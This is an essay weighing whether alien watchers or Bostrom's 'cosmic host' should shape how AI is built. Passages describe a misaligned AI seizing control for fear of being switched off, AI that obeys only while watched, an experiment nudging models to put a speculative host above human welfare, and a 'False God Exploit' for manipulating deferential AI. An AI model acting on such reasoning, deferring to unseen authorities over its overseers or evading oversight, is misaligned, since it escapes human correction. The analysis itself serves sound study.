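Watchers might also have no interest in saving us. In a footnote, Lane remarks that a superintelligence might wipe out its makers but would leave "the galactic threat environment unchanged". A planet with only an AI might be just as dangerous to his watchers as one with an AI and eight billion humans. The watchers would act when the AI became dangerous to them, and it could kill us well before that.

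Wanting information gives the watchers a better reason to help. They could learn little more from a dead civilization, so Vinding thinks watchers with this motive might occasionally step in to prevent human self-destruction. This reasoning applies well to nuclear war but less well to an AI takeover, because the AI could go on to build a civilization of its own. If most expanding civilizations in the universe are run by machines that replaced their makers, the watchers might have come specifically to observe a takeover.

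The watchers would lose whatever humans might have gone on to create, but little of what we have already made, which Lane expects they would have collected by now.

History also doesn't suggest that watchers are inclined to help. If they are here, they allowed two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Lane predicts that they would never try to affect human history, except to end it if we became too dangerous. But none of those disasters threatened to kill everyone, so watchers who wanted humanity to survive could have allowed them and might still act against a rogue AI.

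Alien help might also do harm. Turchin draws on a novel by the Strugatsky brothers in which aliens secretly improve humanity, and argues that even well-meant guidance would take away our freedom. If aliens had prevented the First World War, he writes, we would now be living like domestic animals. He allows that a wise alien mind might see this and step in only to stop a global catastrophe, though we could not count on that.

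#### Weighing rescue against attack

We can compare the benefit and the danger with made-up but moderate numbers. We assume that watchers exist and that a superintelligence from Earth has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and killing everyone unless something stops it. If the watchers had a 25 percent chance of stopping it in time while leaving us alive, they would lower the risk of extinction by 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

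In the other 90 percent of cases, the AI is aligned and we would have been fine without them. Let *q* be the chance that they respond to this AI by killing everyone. The watchers make us safer overall only if

0.9 × *q* < 0.025,

that is, if *q* is below about 2.8 percent. It is hard to be that confident about a power whose main reason for acting may be fear of us. And if the chance that watchers exist is 0.4 percent, then even with *q* at zero they would lower the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Nobody should do less work on AI safety because of that.

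#### An AI that is unsure whether anyone is watching

The possibility of watchers could also protect us by making a misaligned AI more careful. By Bostrom's arithmetic, an expanding civilization that delays for a year loses about a billionth of what it could eventually have. If the AI thought there was even a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody would destroy it for launching probes, it would be better off spending years searching the solar system first. It might also avoid killing people while it searched, in case the watchers were studying them. This protection could work even if there are no watchers, as long as the AI takes the possibility seriously.

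But the possibility of watchers would give humans little protection. An AI could be patient about leaving Earth and still be in a great hurry to control it, because humans might switch it off. It could take power without killing anybody, or keep a few thousand people alive as a precaution. Once it had searched for watchers and found none, it would have one less reason to keep people alive.

### Nothing has happened so far

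If Vinding is right, we should expect the watchers to stop us before our technology can compete with theirs. AI is the technology most likely to get us to that level, and it has advanced rapidly through 2026. Nobody has publicly reported any sign of outside interference.

In *Why Aren't UFOs Flying Over Silicon Valley?*, the philosopher Zimmerman (2024) starts from the UFO researcher Jacques Vallée's idea that a "control system" has long guided a violent and self-destructive humanity. If such a system warned us about nuclear weapons, it should be warning AI developers too. Zimmerman finds the lack of such warnings puzzling and concludes that perhaps there is no control system, or that whoever runs it thinks superintelligence is worth the risk to humankind. Lane's argument suggests another explanation, that hidden watchers don't give warnings because a warning would reveal their presence.

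The puzzle arises only if there were warnings about nuclear weapons, and the evidence for them is weak. Zimmerman's *A Specter is Haunting Us* (2024) repeats claims from Robert Hastings's book *UFOs and Nukes* that during the Cold War unknown objects shut down American and Soviet missiles in their silos, and also began launch sequences before stopping them at the last minute. Vinding mentions similar reports from missile launch officers and suggests checking them against his prediction about self-destruction, but doesn't do so. The claims rest largely on testimony, and the Pentagon's AARO has found no evidence of extraterrestrial activity. Even if the witnesses are right about what they saw, equipment faults or human activity could be responsible. The claims also fit almost any motive, since starting a launch and then stopping it could be a warning, a threat or a test. Turchin adds that visitors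 who couldn't hide their interest in nuclear weapons would probably have fairly limited abilities, because highly capable ones could learn everything they wanted unnoticed. These stories should not change anyone's estimate of what watchers would do about AI.

The lack of interference with AI is better evidence, because many people would probably have noticed if somebody had disabled the largest data centres. Its strength depends on when we would expect the watchers to act. Suppose they would act once AI crossed some threshold, which is equally likely to fall at any point in the 250 years that Vinding allows for reaching the limits of computing power, and that AI has advanced for ten years without any reaction. The chance that we would already have crossed the threshold is 10/250, or 4 percent. Someone who gave a 0.2 percent probability to watchers of this kind should therefore lower it only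 to about 0.19 percent.

Someone who expected the watchers to act well before AI reached its present level should lower their estimate much more. If they had been 90 percent sure that the watchers would have acted visibly by now, their estimate should fall from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent. The lack of visible action counts against Turchin's dormant machines if their threshold is the first capable AI, but hardly at all if they would act only once microscopic robots appear.

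Secret interference is harder to rule out. The effects of Turchin's stalling machines would look like failed experiments, bad ideas and accidents, which are all common in AI research. But AI has kept advancing rapidly, so any such interference has either been ineffective or not yet begun.

Lethal interference is different because it would leave no one to record it. Turchin makes this point about machines that destroy civilizations very early in their development, which we could never observe at work on our own planet, however common they were elsewhere. Likewise, anyone who looks back over the history of AI will find that watchers have not killed everyone. Our survival so far is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the next step is, particularly if the watchers would respond only to a threshold we have not reached.

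The lack of a reaction from any watchers will be more informative as AI gets closer to being able to leave Earth. Vinding's estimate of 250 years assumes steady growth in computing power, but AI that does its own research might cut the remaining time to 20 years. Each year without a reaction would then be about 5 percent of the time the watchers have to act, instead of 0.4 percent. The most decisive test would be to launch a self-replicating probe and see whether anyone stopped it, but if the watchers objected, we might be unable to use the result.

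## Bostrom's argument that AI should respect a cosmic host

Watchers can rescue us, attack us or bargain with us only if they are close enough to act. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that an AI from Earth should show restraint even if none are that close. He thinks beings far more powerful than us probably exist somewhere in all of reality, and he wants us to build superintelligence that respects any rules they may have.

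Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, including other universes if there are any. Cosmic norms are the rules or cooperative arrangements that the host may uphold. A good cosmic citizen is a civilization or AI that respects those norms as it grows powerful.

The paper is a draft (version 0.5) that reads like an outline, with bullet points that Bostrom mostly qualifies with "may" or "might". He first described the host in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), an earlier draft about what morality is. He had discussed a related idea in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014). If nobody works out how to give an AI good values directly, a fallback is to give it goals that make it defer to other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere. In 2014 he presented this deference as a way to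 get a tolerable result for humans, but by 2024 he thought we might owe it to those other minds.

### Ways for a host to exist

Bostrom thinks there probably is a host, mainly because it could exist in several different ways:

- We may live in a simulation, in which case at least one simulator exists. His 2003 argument for this is that either civilizations like ours almost never become able to run many simulations of their ancestors, or those that can almost never do so, or we are almost certainly in one.
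- The universe may be infinite. If it is, and it is much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilizations, some of them extremely advanced. A finite but immense universe would probably contain many too.
- There may be many universes. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict a vast number of them, and string theory seems to allow for a vast number of kinds.
- A god or gods may exist.
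- Humans may create superintelligences that become part of the host.

A cosmic host that we create ourselves is an odd candidate, because it doesn't exist yet. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024) suggests that a future superintelligence might act on the present through loops in time. Bostrom's own remark, that almost all of our lives may take place in the presence of a host we later create, doesn't require time travel. Someone kept alive for centuries by the medicine a superintelligence could provide would spend most of that life alongside it.

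Bostrom gives no overall probability that a cosmic host exists. The fullest critique so far, a LessWrong essay called *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), cites his earlier estimate of a 20 to 30 percent chance that we are simulated. If that chance is 25 percent and the other ways a host could exist are independent of it, they need only a combined one-in-three chance to bring the total to 1 − 0.75 × 2/3 = 50 percent.

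Bostrom also considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A fair quantum coin might decide whether a simulator arises that would create vast numbers of people like us. If the coin lands only one way, we might put the chance that we are simulated at about 50 percent. If it lands both ways, in different branches, the simulated people certainly exist and vastly outnumber the others, so we are probably among them. He adds that this need not change what an impartial person should do, because the expected number of simulated people is the same once we weight each branch by how much it counts.

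No part of Bostrom's argument requires alien watchers in the solar system, and any that exist might or might not have anything to do with the host. He says it is very far from certain that the observable universe contains any other civilization, and "arguably not even likely".

But powerful beings could exist without forming a host that matters to us. An infinite universe could be full of advanced civilizations that never affect each other and agree on nothing. Bostrom's argument also requires that these beings care about what happens here, have some way to influence it, and share some norms.

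### Influence between parties who never meet

Some places may be too far away for any member of the host to reach. A simulator might have to avoid interfering with us because that would spoil the simulation, and some religions teach that God holds back to leave room for free will. Bostrom compares this restraint to that of parents who want their child to take over the family farm. Even if they could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, they might refuse out of respect for the child and still hope the child chooses farming.

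The host may care about such places because it wishes the inhabitants well, or for strategic reasons. For example, one member might want us to behave in a certain way because another member predicts our behaviour and acts on the prediction.

We might also come within the host's reach later, by meeting a more advanced civilization, building a superintelligence that joins the host, or reaching the end of a period in which a simulator had chosen not to interfere. More surprisingly, Bostrom claims that the host could influence us without any contact if each side acts on a model of the other.

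Suppose a civilization in a galaxy we can never reach wants nobody anywhere to run machines that suffer. A superintelligence on Earth wants more happy people to exist, wherever they live. If the Earth AI gives up using such machines, it loses 1 unit of what it values and the distant civilization gains 3. If the distant civilization creates happy people in its own galaxy, it loses 1 unit and the Earth AI gains 3.

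They can't exchange messages, but the distant civilization can model the kinds of AI that young civilizations build. It decides to create the happy people only if it predicts that the Earth AI will give up the machines. The Earth AI, which has its own model of advanced civilizations, works out that this is their policy. If the predictions are right 90 percent of the time, the Earth AI can expect

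0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 units if it complies, and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units if it refuses.

The Earth AI therefore complies. The distant civilization gains 3 units and gives up 1 unit nine times out of ten, so it is 2.1 units better off on average. If it had planned to create the happy people no matter what, or never to create them, the Earth AI would have had no reason to give up anything.

The Earth AI would also have to consider whether such a civilization exists at all. Let *h* be the chance that it does, *a* the accuracy of its predictions, *B* the benefit it can offer and *c* the cost of complying. Complying is worthwhile if

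*h* × *B* × (2*a* − 1) > *c*.

With the numbers above, *h* would have to be more than about 42 percent. If the distant civilization could offer 300 units instead of 3, *h* would only have to be above 0.4 percent. But if its predictions were no better than a coin toss, no offer would be large enough.

This reasoning is controversial even when the predictions are good. Once the distant civilization has made its prediction, nothing the Earth AI does can change it, so someone who counts only what an act causes would tell the AI to refuse and save 1 unit. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from the opposite view, held by some decision theorists, that we should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. He infers that if we take the values of distant civilizations into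 account, they are more likely to do the same for us.

Bostrom doesn't need to win this dispute for every kind of host, because a simulator could watch what we do and then reward or punish us in the ordinary way. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* gives an example of ordinary influence that is indirect. Only a junior manager can directly affect a worker, but the worker still has a reason to track what the senior manager wants, because the senior manager's wishes help determine how the junior manager will respond.

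### Where shared norms might come from

Bostrom allows that the host's members could be anything from at war with each other to completely unified, and he describes two ways many separate beings could come to share norms.

Societies that can consult superintelligent advisers and redesign their own minds may drift towards similar values. Human values haven't converged, but Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence against the idea because our technology and material conditions are about to change so much. He also suggests that nearly all misaligned AIs might be misaligned in the same direction. If so, a host made up of misaligned AIs from many planets could still share a goal.

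They might also coordinate despite having different values. Civilizations that meet could develop norms much as people do, and those that never meet could choose policies by modelling each other, as in the example above. Even enemies can want the same rule. Two countries at war, for example, might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* describes the argument as a ladder of five steps, each depending on the ones below it. Advanced civilizations have to be rational in a sense we would recognize. At least some must be able to coordinate on a large scale and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences have to give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence has to be able to discover them. If each step had a 70 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold with a probability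 of about 17 percent (0.7⁵).

The essay's greatest doubt is about rationality. It cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver's view that human-like intelligence is a recent accident of evolution, and that dolphins and octopuses lack radio telescopes because they don't need them. But a civilization that can simulate planets or cross galaxies must be good at planning, so this objection applies less to the host than to alien life in general. A stronger objection is that beings who are good at planning might not care what strangers do.

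In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom says that cosmic cooperation is worth some investment if it has even a small chance of working. That is reasonable as long as the investment is small.

### Reasons to respect the norms

Bostrom's prudential reason for complying with the cosmic host's norms is that doing so might affect what happens to us. He also gives three kinds of moral reason, which rest on different views of what morality is.

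There is a constitutive reason to respect the host's norms if those norms, or some idealized version of them, are part of what morality consists of. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* explains how they could be. A community's moral norms are roughly the patterns of praise and blame its members would settle on after correcting their obvious mistakes. Communities sit inside larger ones, as families do within nations and nations within humanity, and each can have its own norms. If humanity sits inside a cosmic community, that community's norms would form a "higher morality", and humanity as a whole could be wrong by its standards.

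Derivative reasons come from ordinary duties to cooperate or defer. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. Visitors should follow the rules of the house, including odd ones. New immigrants may have a moral reason to obey laws they did not help make and think mildly harmful, even when nobody would notice a violation.

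If moral truths don't depend on anyone's agreement, we have an epistemic reason to respect the host. It would probably know those truths better than we do, since it is far ahead of us in almost every other field. We can't ask what it thinks, but we can try to imagine how our disputes would look to someone with no stake in them, or to a mind with a different evolutionary history. We could also keep resources in reserve until we know more.

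The drawback of waiting is that our descendants might know the host's norms and not care about them. Some of the prudential reasons to respect the norms depend on our uncertainty about our own position, just as people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor have a selfish reason to choose fair rules. Humanity might later learn that it is in a strong position and lose that reason. Bostrom therefore thinks the host may care what we decide now, particularly whether we steer towards a future that would respect its norms.

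### What a good cosmic citizen would do

Parents usually try to raise children who will be good citizens as well as good to their parents, and Bostrom thinks we should approach AI the same way. A good cosmic citizen would cooperate broadly, respect the host's interests and contribute something to others. It could probably keep part of its resources for its own purposes. If members of the host were fighting, it might help to make peace, though he warns that clumsy meddling can do harm.

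It might also have a say in what the norms should be. Bostrom lists possible voting rules, including one vote per person, per civilization or per joule of free energy, or extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. Humans would presumably do much better with one vote per civilization than with one per joule, but Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on the rule we like best.

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom guesses that cosmic norms would have us avoid harming the kinds of things the host is likely to care about, support cooperation that benefits everyone, and be modest and willing to listen. He suggests rescuing a bumblebee that strays into the house as a way of cooperating with "the great unknown". He also suggests that we secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms. On this guess, the host gives us a reason to expand into space, with humans or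 their AI acting as trustees of the resources they reach. A ban like the one in Hanson's story would instead leave those resources unused.

Our attitude toward the host may matter too. Bostrom thinks a hard, maximizing attitude might itself be wrong, and says that "game theory may be morally suspect". A host that agreed might not be impressed by an AI that complied only because it expected a higher payoff.

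### What the host might want from AI developers

The host has little influence here now, because humans mostly don't know its norms, don't care about them and can't do much beyond one planet. A superintelligence could be better in all these respects. So Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build one, if it expects our region to be better with one.

Almost any host should welcome a superintelligence that shared its aims, because such an AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. A merely cooperative one could still be a useful trading partner, while a quarrelsome one might be worse for the host than none at all. The shutdown safeguard doesn't help if developers wrongly believe their AI shares the host's aims.

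#### Delays

Bostrom thinks the host would probably care little about a delay for its own sake. About 5 percent of all the humans who ever lived are alive now, and some 60 million die each year. Even if superintelligence could have saved them all, the people lost to a year's delay would be about 0.04 percent of everyone who has ever lived. The host may care more about digital minds. Bostrom guesses that their number and sophistication may be doubling about every year, so a one-year pause just before superintelligence could more than double the amount of digital life that comes before it.

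He thinks the host would mind much more if a delay made it likely that nobody ever built superintelligence. Other technologies could kill everyone in the meantime, or a regime could use AI short of superintelligence to censor dissent so well that progress stopped for good. He compares two six-month pauses:

- A developer with a year's lead finds out how to build superintelligence and chooses to spend six months checking its safety measures. Competitors will eventually catch up, so the pause limits itself.
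- Campaigners persuade world leaders to ban all advanced AI models for six months. During the ban, public opinion may harden and the agencies that enforce it may gain power and reasons to extend it.

Bostrom expects the ban to do more to raise the chance that superintelligence is never built. He is much less sure whether building it sooner would give it a character that suits the host better.

Mindplex is partly right that Bostrom is "warming up to the idea that we should build superintelligence fast", but he also says that the host may prefer us to solve the alignment problem first, as long as this doesn't significantly raise the risk that we never build it. On this account, the host would object to an indefinite ban but have little reason to object to a careful developer who waits a few months.

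In a later paper on timing, which considers only people now alive, Bostrom recommends a similar policy. Under many assumptions, he favors moving quickly until advanced AI is possible and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He leaves topics such as theology and trade between superintelligences for possible later work. In August 2026, his home page still listed the paper on the cosmic host and showed no later version.

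#### Goals that a galaxy could satisfy

Bostrom thinks the host may care more about how cooperative an AI is than about what the AI wants. How cooperative it is depends largely on whether a limited amount of resources would satisfy it. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies, although the expected number is the same. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two, and would give up a certain galaxy for a 2 percent chance of 100. That makes it a dangerous neighbour, because it might fight for a small chance of winning everything.

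If failures of alignment tend to produce AIs with competing, resource-hungry goals, the host has a reason to want us to succeed at alignment. But Bostrom sees two complications:

- It may be technically easier to build an AI with modest appetites than one that fully shares human wishes. The host might be content with this AI even if it gave humans nothing.
- If alignment failures generally produce the same goal, and the host consists mostly of AIs that resulted from them, it may want ours to fail too, since it would gain an ally.

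The host's interests could therefore differ from ours on whether AI should be loyal to humans, the question that matters most to people working on AI safety. Bostrom's paper supports making AI cooperative and easy to satisfy much more clearly than it supports making AI loyal.

### How much we could know about the norms

One objection is that nobody can follow rules without knowing what they are. Bostrom replies that we can make some guesses, and that a superintelligence could make better ones. *Superintelligent AIs*, a short text on the values that AIs elsewhere might have, also says that principled guesses are possible. But it says AI safety is too young a field for anyone to know how those values will differ from the values of evolved beings. For example, an AI that had learned to stimulate its own reward might care very little about what happened anywhere else.

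*What can we say about the cosmic host* tries to work out a minimal set of norms for reflective, cooperative minds in a large universe. Under these norms, such minds would keep an accurate picture of the world, give some moral weight to everyone who can be harmed, prioritize preventing extreme suffering, compromise with others in proportion to how closely their decisions are linked, and prefer choices they can reverse.

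These norms look much like the views of a thoughtful person who worries about AI in 2026. That may be because they are the right ones, but the essay assumes minds that already want to cooperate, so it isn't surprising that those minds arrive at cooperative norms. If the norms are this mild, we already have good reasons to follow most of them, and the host gives us little additional reason, but if they require something strange or demanding, we have no idea what it is.

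Bostrom's best answer is that our ignorance of the norms is a reason to build an AI that would keep looking for them and be willing to follow them. But he points out that reasoning and simulation may never show whether a host exists, in which case a superintelligence would need outside evidence, such as a signal.

### Hosts that want opposite things

A host that wants settlers to bring resources under its norms would want us to expand, and a host that likes wilderness would want us to stay home. If we think the two are equally likely and could reward us equally, their wishes cancel out. If we give the first a 5 percent chance and the second 4 percent, we have only as much reason to expand as we would if the first had a 1 percent chance and the second had none.

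Some advanced civilizations might have no wishes for us. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes several kinds, including civilizations that lie dormant until the universe cools and would want only to keep others off their resources. The futurist John Smart thinks advanced civilizations retreat into very small, dense spaces and refuse to send messages, because messages would make younger civilizations too alike. The essay also raises the question of why the host's norms should bind us if most of the powerful civilizations don't belong to it.

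Bostrom can reply that the preferences of possible hosts don't all cancel out. Many different hosts would probably like us to keep agreements and avoid needless cruelty, and very few would want the opposite. The argument is therefore stronger as a guide to how an AI should treat others than to whether it should expand.

There may also be no host yet. The essay suggests that we should then avoid destroying ourselves or causing irreversible damage, and it expresses caution about spreading human values to minds that share none of our biology or history. An AI built to be a good cosmic citizen could behave in much the same way while waiting for a host to form.

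### Why deferring to power might not be moral

*What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms, which last because many parties expect each other to comply, from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. If the host's rules are domination, we may still be wise to obey them, but most of Bostrom's moral reasons for doing so disappear.

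Bostrom addresses a version of this problem in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*. If the powerful have the most influence on norms, and norms determine what is moral, the weak seem to be at the mercy of the strong. He answers that norms protecting the weak can still arise, either from altruists or from an elite that needs allies against another elite, and that higher morality may require care for people who are badly off. He also argues that the meaning of our word "wrong" may be fixed. If so, people in a world whose norm was "might makes right" could use the same words for a different concept, but it still wouldn't be true that might makes right.

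If the norms we already have fix what "wrong" means, the host's norms can't change it, which undermines Bostrom's constitutive reason for respecting them. He could reply that our word always referred to something the host understands better than we do, but then he is relying on the epistemic reason. That reason assumes that being clever makes one good at ethics, but a host could be brilliant at predicting us and have no interest in being good.

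The derivative reasons are also weaker than they look. Train passengers' wishes about a window matter partly because they share the compartment and will be hot if it is shut. Beings in another universe are more like passengers on other trains, so their wishes might count for something, but probably not as much. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it has a stronger claim because they really would be our host, but that wouldn't entitle them to treat us however they like.

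### Lincoln Cannon's religious reading

Some readers already accept deference to a higher power without argument. Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, goes through Bostrom's premises and replaces the host with God, meaning whatever functions as God. Cannon is a Mormon and a transhumanist, someone who hopes people will use technology to go beyond human limits. He thinks it is incoherent to expect humans to become superhuman while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists.

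Cannon finds parallels in Mormon teaching, where God gives up some power over the world so that people can learn to become like God, and influences them without forcing them. He also argues that the host would be kind, because superintelligences of roughly equal power would tend to cooperate, and at the limit their cooperation would look just like compassion. Cannon regards God as entirely natural, whereas Bostrom allows for supernatural members of the host.

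Cannon's argument about compassion doesn't apply to us, because it depends on roughly equal power and we would be far weaker than any member of the host. Equals can cooperate with each other and still treat everyone below them badly, as human elites often have. Identifying the host with God also obscures the possibility that it is a group of rival AIs. His reading shows that much of Bostrom's advice was familiar to religious people long before anyone thought of superintelligence. It also shares religion's difficulty that different people claim to know what the higher power wants.

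### What humans could lose

An AI that serves both humans and the host will sometimes have to choose between them. Bostrom hopes that it would cherish the people who made it and look after us in our old age, and says that "a little might go a long way". If he is right that humans prefer one galaxy for certain to a gamble on 100, we could give up most of the resources within reach and be little worse off. People who think each extra happy life matters as much as the last would see this as a great loss, unless the host used those resources about as well as humans would have.

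Preserving us would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that we might have something to trade for it. Without our help, this region might never have an AI that respects cosmic norms, so we could build one that would protect human interests in return. The essay calls this idea half-baked. The AI would already exist by the time it had to protect us, and it would keep the bargain only if it saw its treatment of its makers as evidence of how other AIs treat theirs, and cared about that. The essay also raises the concern that a future could satisfy every minimal norm and still lack friendship, play and discovery.

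A follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), tested how language models respond when told to take the host seriously. (ECL is evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld describes.) The experimenter used language models to write two sets of principles, one for an AI that gave the host a 10 percent chance of existing and one for an AI that gave it 90 percent. Various models then read these principles and chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's preferences in 30 invented scenarios.

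Gemini 3 Pro put the host's preferences first in 18 percent of cases without any principles and in 35 percent with the 90 percent version of the principles. Claude Opus 4.6's rate changed by only 3 points. Principles that left out aliens and simulations, and kept only reasoning about what policy agents in general should adopt, raised Gemini's rate by 25 points. Most tests used only three runs, the models are now several versions old, and choices in science-fiction stories may be poor evidence of real conduct. Still, the results suggest that a developer's choice of starting model matters, and that principles can make a model more willing to put the host first without mentioning the host.

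The same project had models debate the idea at length. Claude Opus 4.1, playing a sympathizer, gave up defending the host after about 24 turns. It also objected that appealing to the host avoids politics, because it hides the question of what humans should want from AI behind a speculative authority. Gemini described a "False God Exploit", in which someone manipulates an AI that defers to an unseen authority by passing off their own wishes as the authority's. No human overseer could check with the host.

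*What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes giving cosmic norms very little weight in an AI's decisions at first and more as evidence for them accumulates. This limits the damage from a forged message or a mistaken theory, but somebody still has to decide what counts as evidence. If the AI decides, it can talk itself into giving the host more weight. If humans decide, they will probably allow the host very little influence over the AI when they don't want what the host wants.

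## Whether nearby watchers would speak for the cosmic host

An AI that respected cosmic norms would need evidence of what they are. Watchers who broke their silence would prove that at least one much older power exists, and they could state what they wanted, but their wishes may not be the host's. Bostrom mentions contact with a more advanced civilization as one way we might come within the host's reach. He doesn't discuss how we would tell whether that civilization acted for the host or only for itself.

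### A local power and the host

Power near Earth is weak evidence that a civilization belongs to the cosmic host, because the host dominates at the largest scale. A civilization that controlled everything within a billion light years of us would hold about 1/100,000 of the observable universe by volume.

Watchers could be members of the host in good standing, enforcing a rule that the other members accept. They could be members in conflict with the others, so that obeying them would mean taking a side. Or they could be an isolated civilization that made its own rules and has no support from others.

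Neighbouring civilizations might not share rules even within one galaxy. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, scattered simulated civilizations around a ring of the Milky Way and gave each an arrival date and a lifetime. He put two in the same group if a signal from the older one could reach the younger one's planet before the younger one arose, and so the younger one would grow up under existing rules. Most simulation settings produced several groups, which he calls cliques. When civilizations lasted about 100,000 years, a thousand of them arising at nearly the same time still formed about three cliques. A single ancient, long-lived civilization did not unite the rest.

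This is a toy model, and its cliques could merge later. But Forgan concludes that Earth may lie in the region of one clique that happens to prefer non-contact, and that if the whole galaxy follows one rule, somebody probably imposed it.

The same problem affects the more plausible stories about watchers. A rule against visible building is easiest to believe in if a single power reached this region first, because it would not have needed anyone else's agreement. The rule would therefore not be evidence of what anyone else had agreed to.

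### A government, an occupying army and a stranger with a gun

Legal philosophers have long argued about what separates a law from a threat. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin treated law as commands backed by sanctions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, H. L. A. Hart objected that this makes a government no different from a gunman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* explains that Hart thought sanctions can oblige people to conform, but that people have an obligation only where there is a social practice behind the rule.

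Watchers in good standing with the cosmic host would resemble a government. If Bostrom is right that cosmic norms can bind us, an AI should follow the rules these watchers enforce even when they aren't looking, and argue for changes through whatever channels exist.

Watchers in conflict with other members of the host would be more like an occupying army, which has real power but only a limited claim to obedience. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy on occupation* explains that an occupier gains no sovereignty and has to respect existing laws and institutions as far as possible. The *Regulations Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) also forbid an occupier to make the inhabitants swear allegiance to it. An AI under such watchers could sensibly obey orders that kept the peace but refuse to adopt their cause, since adopting it might offend the rest of the host.

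If an isolated civilization gave us orders, we would owe it no more obedience than we owe an armed robber. It could be prudent to comply while it threatened us, but we would have no duty to keep complying once the threat had passed, and we shouldn't help it coerce others. We would still owe it what we owe any neighbour, including not attacking it.

Humans might even be able to use the host's norms against the watchers. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom points out that someone accused of breaking a local rule can answer that the rule conflicts with a higher one. If cosmic norms protect the weak, humans could appeal to them. Bostrom warns that this defense probably fails if it requires the accuser to do much rethinking. He also suggests that people caught between local and higher norms may have to act like skilled diplomats.

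In Hart's account, a developed legal system has rules for identifying valid rules, changing them, and settling disputes about them. We could therefore ask the watchers how they know their rule is valid, who can change it, who decides whether somebody has broken it, and whether it binds them too. Watchers with only force behind them could invent answers, but inventing a consistent legal system is harder than claiming to have one.

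### What physical presence changes

Complying with a distant host was worthwhile if *h* × *B* × (2*a* − 1) > *c*. Once watchers have shown themselves in the solar system, the chance *h* that they exist is 1. They can see what an AI does instead of predicting it, so the accuracy *a* is close to 1. Complying is then worthwhile if the benefit *B*, which now includes not being destroyed, exceeds the cost *c*.

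Nearby watchers who could punish disobedience could influence any AI able to foresee the punishment, even one with no unusual decision theory. A distant host can influence only an AI that lets other parties' predictions guide its choices. Language models seem to lean that way on Newcomb's problem, in which a very good predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a small, certain prize behind. In a June 2025 check, every model left the small prize. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* follows up that check with models current in early 2026. Models have read many discussions of this puzzle, so their answers may not carry over to real choices.

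If nearby watchers can impose a rule on us, complying becomes more rational and less moral, because such a rule is closer to domination than to a norm. But their presence strengthens Bostrom's comparison with train passengers, since they would be close to us, like passengers in the same compartment. It is less clear whose rules would apply. Life on Earth is almost four billion years old, so the watchers are probably the visitors here, though they may have reached the surrounding stars long before us.

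#### Losing the veil of ignorance

Bostrom worries that humanity might lose its selfish reasons for fairness once it knows its own position. His worry draws on the "veil of ignorance", the philosophical idea of choosing rules without knowing who we will be.

Meeting watchers would lift part of the veil by showing us that we were the weaker party, which would give us a stronger selfish interest in rules that protect the weak. But the watchers would have to keep those rules, and they lost their selfish reason to treat us fairly long ago, when they arrived and learned that they were the stronger party here.

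Nearby watchers might still be unsure whether they are living in a simulation, or whether somebody stronger is watching them, and such doubts would make them better neighbours. Bostrom also suggests that a civilization might simply care about other civilizations' disapproval, and they can disapprove of a type of act even if they don't learn of every instance.

#### Obedience that lasts only while somebody is looking

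If watchers relied on force, an AI would obey wherever they could see it. AI developers already face this problem. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training can't instil norms, because following a rule and avoiding detection earn the same reward wherever somebody would notice a violation. It proposes a means of enforcement outside both the training process and anything the AI can write.

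Watchers would be such a separate means of enforcement, but they would enforce their own rules, and only within their reach. An AI that had stayed at home out of fear might behave quite differently in an unguarded star system. The watchers would therefore have some reason to prefer an AI that accepted the rules for their own sake, and to explain the rules to the AI's makers.

### What the watchers' conduct would show

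If the watchers never explained themselves, an AI could try to infer their norms from their actions. As far as we can tell, they have left us alone, allowed suffering on Earth and left nearby resources unused.

#### Leaving us alone

Watchers could have many motives other than respect for leaving us alone. Centauri Dreams reports suggestions that they are waiting for us to grow up enough to join a galactic network, that they let young planets lie fallow, and that they have quarantined us as a danger. Suppose respectful watchers would stay silent with 90 percent probability, and watchers who only wanted to study us with 80 percent. Someone who considered these two motives equally likely should, after observing silence, raise the probability of respect to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent.

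Silence may not be respectful anyway. The novelist James Cambias, quoted by Centauri Dreams, sees "outrageous arrogance" in hands-off rules because those who make them ignore what the watched species wants and deny it a choice. His criticism would apply to any watchers near us, since they have not asked whether we want to know they are there.

#### Allowing suffering

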